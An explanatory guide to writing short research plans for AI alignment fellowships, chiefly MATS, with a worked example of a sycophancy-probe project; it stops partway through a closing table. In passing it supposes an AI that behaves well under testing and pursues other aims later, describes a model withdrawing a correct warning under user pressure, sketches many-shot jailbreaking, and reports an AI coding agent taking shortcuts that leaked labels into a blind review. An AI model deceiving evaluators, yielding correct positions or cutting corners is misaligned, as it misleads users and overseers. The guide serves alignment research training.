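# Writing a Short Research Plan Before an AI Alignment Project

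## What is a short research plan, and who asks for one?

In fellowships that train newcomers to AI alignment, a research plan is a few pages in which a researcher explains why a project matters, what they will do, what they expect to produce and what could go wrong. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and it is part of the wider field of AI safety. Most of the public evidence about these plans comes from one program, MATS, a 10-to-12-week research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers.

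MATS participants, now called fellows (formerly "scholars"), arrive with little time and a project to settle. The latest cohort had ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, fellows could expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, the experienced researcher who supervises the project. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of two hours a week and a mean of three for an earlier cohort. Over ten weeks, two hours a week comes to about 20 hours of a mentor's time, compared with about 400 hours of the fellow's own work. A fellow can go a long way in the wrong direction between meetings, which is the basic reason to write the reasoning down where somebody else can check it.

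Some fellows have much more choice over their project than others. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reported in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that about a quarter of fellows had total control over their research direction, about a quarter received a project or picked one from a list, and the rest fell somewhere in between. The amount of choice still varied in Autumn 2026. The mentors of a group on cybersecurity benchmarks set the direction and left the tactics to the fellows, while a biosecurity mentor offered wide latitude to scope a project from scratch. In the group that Anthropic researchers run, fellows heard a round of pitches and had about a week to try projects out before stating their preferences. So a fellow may use the plan to defend their own idea, or mostly to show that they understand why the mentor wanted the work done.

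MATS's instructions from 2023 to 2025 all include two terms. A *threat model* is an account of how AI could cause serious harm, which the fellow hopes to make less likely. A *theory of change* is the chain of steps by which the project's results would reduce that harm. Suppose a fellow wants to detect lying by building a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. The threat model might be an AI system that behaves well under testing and pursues other aims once people rely on it. The theory of change would then describe how the probe could lead to fewer such systems in use. The probe has to work on models other than the one the fellow studied, a developer has to run it before release, and someone with authority has to hold back the release if the probe detects lying. The fellow won't carry out most of those steps in ten weeks, which is a good reason to write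 them out.

### Research managers

Fellows also work with a research manager, a member of the program's staff who helps them plan and keeps projects moving. Until late 2023, MATS had no research managers and instead offered "Scholar Support", optional coaching on planning, productivity and careers from staff who did not usually meet the mentors. That autumn, it tried compulsory weekly check-ins with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. A staff member asked each fellow how the project was going, what was holding it up, what computing it needed and whether the fellow had feedback for Perez, then condensed the answers into a weekly report. Perez told MATS that the reports gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins, and the program moved most of its support to the new model for Winter 2023-24.

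Research managers help directly with the plan. In that winter cohort they ran a workshop and office hours on it, and one fellow said a manager had prompted them to think about theory of change. The overall benefit of research management seems real but modest. In self-reports to Rocket and colleagues, the median fellow said it had helped them accomplish 10% more and valued it at $1,000. By 2026 research managers were meeting most fellows and mentors every week.

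### The MATS plan from 2023 to 2026

In Summer 2023, MATS required a "Scholar Research Plan" halfway through a research phase of about eight weeks. The winter cohort that followed had the same rule. Its research phase ran from 8 January to 15 March 2024, so the plan was due around 10 February, after nearly five weeks of work.

MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the brief for its Summer 2024 cohort, is the fullest public account of what MATS wanted in a plan. Fellows had until 6 pm on Friday 19 July to submit roughly two to five pages. MATS estimated that this would take five to eight hours, though it expected some people to spend much longer. Eight hours is only 2% of a ten-week program at 40 hours a week. Fellows could use bullet points, leave questions open, write in the first person and submit one document for a whole team. MATS attached a scoring rubric to the brief.

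The name has changed since then. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026), an unsigned analysis, reports that internal records use "Scholar Research Plan" (SRP) for the next two cohorts and "Final Research Plan" (FRP) for the one after, which also had a different rubric. In January 2026 MATS (2026) told applicants for the coming summer that the first milestone had "in the past" been a "Project Proposal or Research Plan", which left the format open. The only mention on the Autumn 2026 page is that fellows "traditionally" submit a plan midway through, with no page count, deadline or rubric. The 2024 brief is therefore still the best public guide, but it is more than two years old, and current fellows should put their own cohort's instructions first.

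A MATS plan differs from a one-page proposal written before any experiment. It is often longer than two pages, and the fellow writes it after starting the work. In 2024, MATS said the plan should focus on work the fellow had done and would continue during the program. According to MATS, one Summer 2026 mentor aimed to settle each fellow's topic by week two, well before any midway deadline. By week five, a fellow has certainly heard the mentor's reactions and may have a failed experiment or two to draw on. Evidence about how well these plans work therefore applies only partly to a proposal written on the first day.

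### What the plan is for

In 2023 MATS gave three reasons for requiring a research plan. It wanted to develop fellows' ability to contribute to "goal-oriented research strategy", to evaluate them for the extension phase (further months of funded research after the main program), and to make a later grant proposal easier to write. The 2024 brief gives much the same reasons. Writing the plan should push fellows to examine their project's theory of change critically, and the plan should give MATS, and possibly an outside grant manager, data on the cohort's projects. MATS also modelled the plan on its idea of a perfect application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker from which many fellows sought funding after the program. In both 2023 cohorts many fellows reused parts of their plans in applications to the fund, and one of its grantmakers, Thomas Larsen, ran a session for them on how it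 made decisions.

These uses conflict. Someone writing a plan in order to think should focus on the weakest step in the argument and be willing to conclude that the project is a poor one. A grant applicant is trying to get funded, and MATS's brief accordingly encouraged fellows to learn to explain their work "persuasively and tactfully". A program that wants data needs every plan to cover the same headings so that graders can compare them, even if a given project's difficulties lie elsewhere. MATS tried to reconcile these uses by asking for reasoning transparency, meaning that writers should make clear what they are assuming and how sure they are. That helps, since a good funder also wants to know about the doubts, but applicants still have an incentive to persuade.

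In 2023 Rocket and colleagues observed that fellows can be reluctant to reveal problems to their mentors, because mentors evaluate them for progression and may also speak to grantmakers. MATS therefore kept its coaching staff separate from everyone who evaluated fellows. Evaluators do see the research plan, though, and MATS told the 2024 cohort to assume that their mentors would read it and take it into account. Nobody has measured how much this leads fellows to play down their doubts, but it would be surprising if it had no effect. One workable approach is to write a blunt version first, discuss it with a research manager, and then adapt it for graders and funders.

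The uses also call for different deadlines. A plan that helps somebody choose a project should come early, while a grant application should come late, when there are results to include. A deadline halfway through the program looks like a compromise, but the timing of feedback in 2024 suggests that it served the later use better. MATS told fellows to expect comments on their plans by the end of the summer program, when the comments could still shape an extension or a grant application but hardly the summer's research. Fellows who wanted help sooner had to show drafts to their mentor, the research managers or their peers, which MATS encouraged.

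By 2026, MATS's own analysis supported using the plan mainly to help fellows think. MATS recommended keeping the plan as a "forcing function", a deadline that makes fellows do work they might otherwise put off, and advised against using the grades as a stand-in for mentors' judgments of quality.

### What rides on it

The main reward is a place in the extension phase, which lasted 4 months in 2024 and now lasts 6 to 12, with a stipend, computing resources and continued mentorship. Looking back on the phase that began in April 2024, MATS reported that many fellows considered it the only part of the program in which they produced work that outsiders could easily judge.

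The plan's weight in that decision has varied between cohorts. For Summer 2023, grades counted alongside mentor endorsements and outside funding. The retrospective on Winter 2023-24 is less clear, since grades "occasionally inform" decisions in one passage and are one of three listed criteria in another. The Summer 2024 brief put the mentor's assessment first. For the following winter, MATS (2024) told applicants that acceptance depended largely on mentor endorsement and external funding and did not mention the plan, although fellows still had to write one. MATS (2025) named mentor endorsement and double-blind review of the mid-program plan as the main grounds for Summer 2025. By January 2026, that review had widened to cover the program's milestones, which also include a poster presentation.

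In a double-blind review, fellows and reviewers do not know each other's identities. A fellow's reputation and the mentor's knowledge of the project therefore don't help, and the reviewer cannot fill in a step missing from the written argument.

Still, a mediocre plan probably keeps few fellows from getting an extension if their mentors want them to stay, because MATS accepts most applicants and the mentor's opinion has counted in every version of the rules. MATS accepted 25 of the 33 fellows who applied after Summer 2023, and 72% of the 50 who applied after the next cohort. In recent cohorts, it has accepted roughly 80%.

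### Other programs

AI Safety Camp, a three-month online program, asks project leads for a proposal before they have a team. Leads must normally have some research experience, and they can recruit a team only if the organizers accept the proposal. For the edition that ran from January to April 2026, first drafts were due on 28 September and refined versions on 19 October. Organizers commented on the drafts, guaranteed at least one call to everyone who applied on time, and judged only the refined version. They then published the accepted proposals so that people could apply to join the teams. Work began on 12 January, twelve weeks after the final deadline for proposals.

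In an older version of its proposal template, AI Safety Camp told project leads to write for potential applicants, starting with a summary of 50 to 200 words. For leads unsure what to put in the main part, it offered optional questions, including how success would reduce risk, what the first step is, what the backup plan is, and what the most and least ambitious versions of the project would be. The template also separates two kinds of problem that newcomers tend to confuse. Steps that prove harder than expected belong under planning, while a separate section covers ways the project could make the world worse, such as by speeding up AI capabilities. The organizers reject projects that they think would advance capabilities more than safety.

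ERA, a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, England, chooses fellows before their projects are settled. Applicants for the cohort that starts in January 2027 answered short essay questions, and staff help fellows develop their ideas and find mentors only after the final offers, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship* page. The match with a mentor depends partly on the fellow's research proposal, background and career goals, so the proposal's most important reader is a research manager deciding who should supervise the work. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes the mentor as an outside expert in the subject and the research manager as a member of ERA's core team who handles project management and gives research feedback where their expertise overlaps. An earlier, eight-week edition of ERA required a research abstract, including a theory of change, by the end of the first week.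 That abstract is much closer than the MATS plan to a proposal written before the work.

Until 2025, Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, chose fellows first and found them mentors later. Pivotal's *Applications open* (2025) describes a "mentor-first" approach, in which candidates apply to particular mentors, who have already thought about which contributions would be most valuable, so that projects are well scoped from the start. Research managers still help fellows with scoping each week (Pivotal, 2026), but much of the case for the project exists before the fellow arrives.

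## What should the plan say, and how is each part written?

In its Summer 2024 rubric, MATS gave 20 points to the threat model, 40 to the theory of change and 40 to planned activities and outputs. Later rubrics differed, so the weights are only a guide to emphasis. Rocket and colleagues report that ten former fellows graded the previous cohort's plans. Such a grader knows AI safety but may never have worked on the fellow's topic, so the plan has to explain its jargon.

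MATS also asked for a description of at most 120 characters and an abstract of at most 1,000. Writing the short description is useful because a fellow who has a topic but no question will struggle to do it. Here is one for an invented project: "Does a sycophancy probe trained on short Q&A transcripts still work in long conversations?" Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. The invented fellow has ten weeks, a labelled set of single questions and answers, and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and inspect.

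### Threat model (20 points)

Graders ask whether the fellow has explained how much the proposed work could reduce the threat, and how feasible and neglected that work is. All three questions are about the work, so a page on how badly AI could go wrong earns little credit.

A weak answer for the probe project would be "Sycophancy is a form of misalignment, and misaligned AI could be catastrophic." That sentence would fit any project on sycophancy, and a grader can't learn from it what a probe would change. A stronger (and equally invented) answer describes a particular course of events:

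> Developers ask an AI system whether a new model is safe to release. It gives a correct warning, they argue with it for an hour, and it withdraws the warning. Tests with one or two messages would not have revealed this weakness. A probe on the system's activations could have flagged the reply in which it withdrew the warning.

The fellow then needs evidence. On importance, two papers support the claim that very short tests can miss sycophancy. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. Chat models gave up the correct position in 0% to 57% of conversations within five turns and in 20% to 97% within 25, depending on the model and the kind of question. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used gentler conversations with five replies each and found that models either slowly became sycophantic or over-corrected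 into detachment.

Tractability is also easy to argue. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that linear probes, which are among the simplest classifiers, can detect sycophancy from a model's internal components. Tang and colleagues add some indirect support. In models whose written reasoning they could read, the reasoning often still contained the correct position when the reply gave way (in 50% to 89% of the turns they analyzed). Written reasoning is not the same as internal activity, but this result makes it more plausible that the internal activity contains a signal a probe could detect.

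The project is weakest on neglectedness. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) already predicts sycophancy from a model's hidden states in conversations of several turns. A strong plan would cite that paper and narrow the claim to what may still be open: whether a probe built from cheap, short transcripts also works on long conversations. Funders want this comparison too, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Proposal Writing Guidelines* require one. Finding such a paper is rarely a reason to give up. Perez (2024) observes in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* that junior researchers tend to overestimate how close other people's work is to their own.

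### Theory of change (40 points)

Graders ask how the research would affect the threat, whether that mechanism seems reasonable and which assumptions it depends on. "This work will help developers detect sycophancy and make AI safer" answers the first question in form only. Written out as steps, the invented project's theory of change is easier to attack:

> 1. A probe trained on short transcripts also flags sycophantic replies late in long conversations.
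> 2. The method works on the larger models that companies release.
> 3. A company's testing team runs the probe before release, because it costs less than having a second model read every conversation.
> 4. When the probe flags too many replies, the company retrains the model or delays its release.
> 5. The company's models withdraw fewer correct warnings when users argue.
>
> Step 1 is the least certain step. There is about a 35% chance that the probe keeps most of its accuracy in long conversations.

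Some evidence supports that pessimism. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that sycophancy and deception probes trained directly on raw activations generalized less well to new datasets than probes trained on a few directions derived from different personas. The invented fellow plans to use raw activations, so a grader who knows this result will expect the plan to address it. The 35% is only a guess, but it gives the mentor something to disagree with, and it meets the rubric's separate requirement for reasoning transparency.

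The fellow's experiments directly test the weakest link, which is a good choice. Step 3 may be nearly as weak, and no experiment in the project tests it, but the fellow can name the audience. "The AI safety community" is too vague to help. "The people who run pre-release tests at a company that ships open-weight models" is specific enough that the fellow can find two of them, send a one-page outline, and ask whether they would use such a probe and what false-alarm rate they would accept. If nobody would use it at any accuracy, it is better to learn that in the first week. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, one of the most common failings in otherwise well-written proposals is that reviewers cannot see why the project would matter to society. Some good projects have no present-day audience because they prepare for a later situation or mainly teach the fellow a subject, and in those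 cases the plan should say so.

The theory of change section also includes a risk analysis. Graders look for failure modes, for "dual-use" or "infohazard" concerns (ways the research or its publication could help someone do harm), and for a plan to mitigate both. "The probe might not work" is a weak entry because it doesn't give the fellow anything to do. A more useful entry is that the probe could score well just by detecting that the user is upset, since Tang and colleagues found that models weakened their position in 44.3% of the turns in which the simulated user made an emotional appeal. To check for this, the fellow would add conversations in which the user is upset and the model holds firm.

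The project could do harm in at least two ways. First, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* used directions taken from its probes to steer the model's behavior, and a company that wanted more flattering chatbots could steer in the opposite direction. The method is already public, so the extra danger is probably small. Second, developers who use a working probe could end up making models colder. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that evaluations which treat any acknowledgment of a user's feelings as suspect push models towards cold, dismissive replies. A probe could have the same effect if its training labels confuse sympathy with agreement with a false claim, so the fellow should label the two separately.

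### Planned activities and outputs (40 points)

Rocket and colleagues say this part comes from the SMART principles, which the rubric uses as headings: specific, measurable, attainable, realistic and time-bounded. Graders ask whether the activities and outputs are concrete, whether the results would reveal success or failure, and whether there is enough time, mentorship and money for computing. They also ask how the timeline might change if planned work fails.

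"Investigate how well probes generalize and aim for a publication" fails nearly all of these tests. Duvenaud, in *Project Proposal Grading Rubric*, which he wrote for a university course, has a good remedy. Students list each activity with a time estimate, and for each proposed result they write what a reader could learn from it. For the invented project, that could look like this:

| Working days | Activity | What a reader would learn |
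|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Generate 200 long conversations and count those in which the model gives way | Whether this model is sycophantic often enough to study |
| 3–17 | Build a hand-checked test set of 1,500 long conversations | How reliably people can label sycophancy |
| 18–22 | Train the probe on short transcripts and test it on short and long ones | How much accuracy it loses |
| 23–27 | Train a second probe on long conversations, and ask a language model to judge the same transcripts | Why accuracy fell, and whether a probe is worth having |
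| 28–42 | Write a paper and release the code and data | |
| 43–50 | Spare | |

The comparisons on days 23 to 27 are easy to leave out, but the main result is hard to interpret without them. If the second probe works and the first does not, the short training data caused the failure. If both fail, the cause is something else, perhaps the labels. The plan includes a language model judge because a probe that does worse than reading the text has little practical use. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting, and designing new ones only after those have failed.

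The fellow could make success measurable by aiming for a probe that catches 70% of sycophantic replies in long conversations while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of the other replies. Three weeks for the paper is realistic, since Perez puts the usual time at two to four weeks or more, and longer for a first paper. MATS also wanted a brief outline of what would come after the program if the project worked, and the obvious candidate here is step 2, the larger models. A fellow who writes the plan halfway through would report the first rows of the table as results.

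### Which experiment should come first?

Perez recommends trying to "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate", a rule he takes from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. In practice, this means starting with the tasks that are likely to fail and quick to try. Many people start instead with the work they know how to do.

In the invented project, call building the test set task A. It takes 15 working days and succeeds with probability 0.9. Task B, the count of sycophantic conversations, takes 2 days and succeeds with probability 0.4. Suppose that the two are independent, that a failure shows only at the end of a task, and that either failure ends the project. The fellow always pays for the first task, and pays for the second only if the first succeeds:

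- A first: 15 + 0.9 × 2 = 16.8 expected days
- B first: 2 + 0.4 × 15 = 8 expected days

In either order, a project has a 36% chance of completing both tasks and takes 17 days if it does. The 8.8 days saved come entirely from projects that fail.

For two tasks, the better one to start with is the one with the higher chance of failure per day of work. B has 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.3 and A has 0.1 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.007, so B should go first. Nobody knows these probabilities to one decimal place, but the order would be the same even if B had a 98% chance of success. Precise estimates only start to matter when tasks are closer in length and risk.

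The fellow can also test a long task on a small scale before committing to it. For example, two people could label the same 30 conversations in an afternoon. If they keep disagreeing about what counts as sycophancy, the 15-day version will fail for the same reason. Encouragingly, a human annotator agreed with the automated judge that Tang and colleagues used on 88% of 100 sampled turns.

Perez follows the same logic when he tries to get a model to do something. He starts by typing 10 to 100 messages into an ordinary chat window. Next he adds a few worked examples to the prompt, then as many labelled examples as will fit. He then tries best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the best. He trains the model on examples only after these steps, and leaves reinforcement learning, the slowest and most complicated option, until last. Perez says this order may not carry over directly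 to interpretability, the probe project's field, but he offers it as an illustration of how to prioritize. The invented fellow could spend an hour arguing with the model by hand before automating 200 conversations, and try the probe code on the smallest available model before running it on the target model.

### Setting a kill criterion

A kill criterion is a result and a date, fixed in advance, at which the project stops or changes direction. Neither MATS's 2024 brief nor Perez's tips use the term, though the brief's questions about failure modes and a changed timeline cover much the same thing. The term is familiar from general advice on quitting, notably from Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who wrote *Quit* (2022), though it is unclear whether she coined it. Wharton Global Youth's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It’s Time to Quit* gives the usual form, which is to quit if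 you have or haven't reached a certain state by a certain date. Duke's reason for deciding beforehand is that people judge badly in the moment and tend to quit too late once they have already invested in something. Notes on an interview with her, Coaching for Leaders' *How to Quit Bad Stuff Faster, with Annie Duke*, also include advice close to Steinhardt's, to work out the hard thing first and beware of false progress. An example of false progress would be spending fifteen days polishing a test set that the project turns out not to need.

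Task B converts easily into a kill criterion:

> If by the end of day 2 the model has given way in fewer than 40 of 200 conversations, counting only those in which its first answer was correct, do not build the test set.

The number 40 comes from the time available for checking. Perez advises against using fewer than about 300 examples when a clean signal matters, so the fellow wants 300 sycophantic conversations in the final test set. One person checking 100 conversations a day can check 1,500 in 15 days, so at least 20% of them must be sycophantic, which is 40 in 200. If the true rate were 5%, the fellow would have to check 6,000.

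Published rates help estimate the project's chance of passing. In the SPINE tests on questions with a false premise, the small open-weight model Olmo3-7b-Instruct had given in by turn 25 in 90 of 100 conversations. But in 37 of those, its first answer had already failed to state the correct position, which suggests ignorance more than sycophancy. The other 53 would correspond to about 106 in 200, well above the threshold. The invented fellow still puts the chance at only 0.4 because SPINE's simulated user brings a new argument every turn, while this project needs ordinary conversations in which the user returns to the point now and then. The estimate should be much higher for a project that copies SPINE's harsher method.

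The plan should also say what happens if the count falls short of the criterion. If the true rate were exactly 20%, chance alone could produce anywhere from about 29 to 51 sycophantic conversations in 200, so a near miss justifies one more day with a somewhat more insistent user. The plan should set that one-day limit in advance. If the second count also falls short, the fellow could fall back on what AI Safety Camp calls the least ambitious version of a project, here a short post on how rarely the model gives way in everyday conversation.

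A kill criterion should describe something that would prevent the project from getting an answer. A poor score for the probe should not count, because it would answer the fellow's question, and the testing teams in step 3 would want to know that a probe trained on short transcripts is unreliable.

Fellows should drop weak directions quickly, but someone who changes project after every setback has to keep doing new reading and writing new code, and never stays with one problem long enough to learn much about it. Fixed dates for deciding whether to continue help, because between them the fellow can work without reconsidering the project every morning. Leaving the invented project on day 3 would waste very little work, and the code that generates conversations would be useful for most other questions about sycophancy. Switching to a more exciting idea in week six would leave only four weeks,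 three of which the fellow had set aside for writing.

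## Can a plan written too early harm exploratory work?

The invented probe project was easy to plan because it began with a definite question. Many alignment projects begin with much less, such as a strange behavior that nobody has explained. For those there is a serious argument against writing a plan in the first week:

1. Early in a project, the researcher often does not know which question is worth asking.
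2. A plan has to name hypotheses, outputs and dates anyway.
3. Once the researcher has written the plan, and a grader or funder has approved it, dropping it is costly.
4. So the researcher keeps testing a hypothesis they picked before they knew much. Or they have no hypothesis and conclude that they are behind.

Experienced mentors broadly agree that early research questions are often the wrong ones. Whether a plan has to name a hypothesis, and how hard it is to drop one, depends on the program and on how the fellow writes the plan.

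### Nanda's four stages

The argument owes most of its force to Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. In 2025, having supervised more than 20 papers, he divided research into four stages:

- Ideation means choosing a problem. It can be quick if a mentor supplies one.
- Exploration aims at gaining information. The researcher runs many fast experiments, plots the data in different ways and follows up whatever looks odd.
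- Understanding begins when the researcher can write down a specific hypothesis and say what evidence would count for or against it. The aim is to find out whether it is true.
- Distillation turns the findings into a few claims, with enough evidence to persuade a skeptical reader.

Projects often return to an earlier stage, for instance when a test shows that the hypothesis made no sense. Nanda thinks junior researchers get stuck early because they believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They expect to have a clear goal and an obvious next step, and feel bad when they don't. In his experience, researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what their plan is.

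His September 2025 advice to newcomers goes further. For practice projects of one to five days, which he expects people to throw away, he writes, "You don't need a plan, so long as you're learning." He still says that someone who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and that it is fine to pick another problem after two or three dead ends. He also wants people to stop and think of alternatives before any experiment that takes more than 30 minutes. A researcher can follow this advice and still write a half-page note on what they hope to find out by Friday.

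Nanda also worries that researchers who aim for a conference paper from the start may choose questions that look good over questions that matter, and collect the kind of evidence that reviewers like. In its 2024 rubric, MATS asked for specific outputs and listed a paper submission among its examples. A fellow could follow the rubric in good faith and end up choosing a project by how publishable it sounds. This may be the most realistic way for an early plan to do harm.

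### Perez's three phases

Ethan Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* describes three phases of a project. In the exploratory phase, a researcher asks colleagues which problems are important, skims papers and builds prototypes that take a day or less, then writes up the results to get feedback. The execution phase takes up the "vast majority" of the project. Experiments run almost constantly, and Perez keeps most of them under about 16 hours so the results are ready the next morning. In the writing phase, the researcher writes the paper and runs any missing experiments.

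Perez therefore seems to expect a much shorter period of confusion than Nanda does. Part of the reason is that Perez wrote his tips for experiments on language models and explicitly left out interpretability, where researchers more often start from a puzzle. He also tells junior researchers to take their general direction from someone senior and to explore lower-level questions, such as which methods might work. A fellow with an assigned question skips much of the stage in which an early plan could do harm.

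In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez say that a project usually starts in "de-risk mode", with quick, disposable code to test whether an idea is feasible, and moves to "extended project mode" once it needs careful engineering. Perez does about 75% of his work in de-risk mode. Work on many-shot jailbreaking, which gets past a model's safety training by filling the prompt with examples of bad behavior, began as roughly 50 lines of code.

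Yet the same guide advises people in both modes to "invest in a project plan". The plan should give the motivation and goals and list every experiment the researcher can think of, and peers should comment on it. So even a mentor who likes to try things fast clearly defends early written plans. The plan he and Hughes recommend also leaves researchers fairly free to change direction, because a long list of possible experiments does not commit them to a particular one.

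### Who makes the objection outright?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, comes closest to arguing that an early plan can harm exploratory work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team urged researchers to connect their work to a theory of change and to test it on concrete tasks. Ngo replied in the comments that this kind of reasoning "steers people away from making important scientific contributions", which he said often come from open-ended curiosity. He argued that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs in advance, and he asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying.

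Ngo was writing about research strategy in general and did not mention fellowship assignments, but his argument applies to a rubric that gives 40 of its 100 points to the theory of change. Advice about exploration mostly implies the narrower claim that a few pages of planning can spoil a ten-week project.

The appeal to Darwin is weaker than it seems, because he spent five years on the *Beagle* before he had his theory, and a fellow has ten weeks. People also remember Darwin because his wandering led to a discovery, and hear little about naturalists who wandered and found nothing. Other commenters raised different objections to Ngo. One thought that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Another suggested that curiosity was also the main driver of AI progress, and so of the dangers that alignment researchers now worry about.

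In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, Mark Xu writes that "unguided exploration is seldom that useful" and tells researchers to ask what they hope to learn before starting a calculation. His method cycles between deciding what an algorithm should do, proposing one and looking for cases that break it. He would start to worry after spending about three days on any one of these steps without the others to correct him.

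The DeepMind team gives examples on both sides. In one, Christina Lu led a MATS project, mentored by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, that began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. Her team tried things for a month or two without a clear goal, and eventually found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to track the character. They needed that direction before they could set concrete tests, such as whether pushing the model along it made the model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team thinks the project might have made no progress if Lu's team had tried to define such tests at the start.

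On the other side, the DeepMind team found that searching through training transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro was much less productive before it had a goal. The team also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable parts, and now believes it lost time by improving technical scores instead of checking whether the tool helped with a real task. These are anecdotes from people who had a view to support. Still, for a typical fellow, drifting is probably a bigger danger than planning too early. Lindsey's team often gets to study new frontier models before almost anyone else, so its open-ended searches are more likely to find something than a fellow's.

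### How hard is it to drop a plan?

Barry Staw studied commitment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) by asking 240 business students to play an executive who divides research money between two parts of a company. Some students chose which part to fund and then learned that it had done badly. For others, a predecessor had made the choice. When the students divided a further $20 million, those who had made the failed choice themselves gave that part about $13 million on average, compared with $8 million to $10 million in the other conditions.

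So people put more into a failing project when they chose it. But Staw tested responsibility for a choice, and the students in his study wrote no plan. A fellow who happens on an idea in week one and gets attached to it could find it just as hard to drop, even without a written plan.

Nanda's training program for the Winter 2023-24 cohort shows how a project's direction can become fixed before there is a written plan. According to Rocket and colleagues, he accepted 30 trainees, taught them for three weeks and then had them do a two-week research sprint in pairs. He chose 10 people for the main program, mostly based on the sprint, and the accepted pairs continued their sprint projects. By the time MATS asked them for a written plan, they had worked for nearly seven weeks, so the plan came too late to distort their exploration. If anything fixed their direction too early, it was the sprint,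 because they had only two weeks to impress a mentor and therefore had good reason to choose a project that would show results quickly.

MATS also allowed for changes to the plan, telling the 2024 cohort that the assignment "should not get in the way of conducting research" and that their work could deviate somewhat from it. Changes become harder once funding is involved, since a fellow whose project changed significantly during the extension phase might have to contact the Long-Term Future Fund for advice. That is a reason to describe the grant in terms of a question, so that a change of method does not look like a change of project.

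The midway deadline gives even slow teams time to explore. Boyd Kane, a fellow from January to March 2026, writes in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* that his team spent about five of the 12 weeks "just exploring", while most teams seemed to take two weeks at most. A plan due in week six would still have come after his team's exploration. The objection applies much more to programs that require a plan in the first week, as an earlier edition of ERA did with its research abstract.

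### Planning without a hypothesis

A plan can commit the researcher to a question and a time limit, and leave the hypothesis for later. The DeepMind team recommends this for exploratory projects. Researchers choose a setting where useful findings seem likely, fix the length of the exploration in advance, and follow their curiosity until the time is up. Every few days they stop to ask what the big idea is. At the end they look for a concrete test of what they found, preferably after talking to someone outside the project. If they have no test but want to continue, they get one extension of fixed length. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working.

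The team often suggests that less experienced researchers add a tentative task. The researcher picks a concrete goal, works towards it for a few days, then keeps or replaces it. This gives them something to do each morning, which may matter more than whether the first goal was right.

MATS's 2024 rubric listed open questions among the specifics that graders should look for. A fellow who is still exploring at the deadline can therefore say so instead of inventing a hypothesis, although a grader may still prefer a tidier plan.

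### Does planning reduce pivoting?

Early plans might help by discouraging people from repeatedly changing projects and losing time to each switch. Some evidence from MATS looks relevant. In Summer 2023, the number of fellows who named their publication record as a career obstacle rose during the program. In Winter 2023-24 it fell, though over 60% still named it at the end. Rocket and colleagues thought this suggested that the winter fellows had concentrated on a publishable project "instead of pivoting repeatedly", and said it matched their own impressions.

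Fellows reported their obstacles in the survey, but nobody counted how often they pivoted. They might have worried less about publications because they had a paper under way, their mentor had reassured them, or the program lasted about ten weeks instead of eight. The winter cohort also had different fellows and 16 new mentors, and research managers had replaced the old coaching.

The plan requirement can't explain the difference either, because both cohorts had to write a plan halfway through. MATS revised the assignment between the two cohorts, but it credited the new version, together with workshops, with making grant writing easier and did not claim that it reduced pivoting. A real test would randomly assign some fellows to write an early plan, then compare how often each group changed projects and what those changes led to.

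Less pivoting would not always be an improvement. Nanda advises people who are working up to their first full projects to work in sprints of one or two weeks, and to move on after each one unless the project looks truly promising. Perez thinks it is fine to switch when a project stops being productive. Both describe changes made after learning something, which a count of pivots would not distinguish from changes made out of boredom.

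### Cheap experiments and AI agents

If an AI agent can build and run an experiment in an afternoon, there is less reason to argue about it on paper first. The most detailed 2026 account of this comes from Kane, a MATS fellow who used Claude for all his coding. He stopped running jobs overnight once he realized that 32 processors could do in half an hour what two do in eight hours. MATS paid for the computing, with a budget of $1,000 per fellow per week.

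But Kane's attention was still limited. He settled on two substantial experiments at a time. When he tried four, all of them had critical logical flaws, because he could not keep enough of each in his head to supervise Claude properly. He also found that Claude took shortcuts that weakened the science. When asked to set up a blind review of two datasets, it often put the name of the behavior in the file name, so the reviewer knew what to look for. At weekly meetings with his mentors, he sometimes learned that a full day's work could never have succeeded.

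These problems call for a few sentences before each experiment on what it should show and what result would count against the idea. A longer plan for the whole project would not have caught them. Writing the prediction first also makes it harder for the researcher or the agent to explain away a bad result.

AI agents do best when someone has already defined success. In a 2026 study, Anthropic had agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, and the agents' methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Anthropic chose these problems partly because simple measures can track success on them. An agent can search through many methods once it has a score to improve, but a researcher who is still exploring doesn't have one yet. When experiments take little effort, researchers can more easily postpone the hypothesis, but a badly chosen goal does more harm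 because an agent can pursue it very efficiently.

### Which plan fits which stage?

A researcher is ready to write a full plan once they can describe a result that would prove them wrong. Until then, they should write half a page with a question and a stopping date, and expect to replace it.

| Stage | Write down | Leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | A few candidate problems and why each matters | The choice, until a mentor has seen the list |
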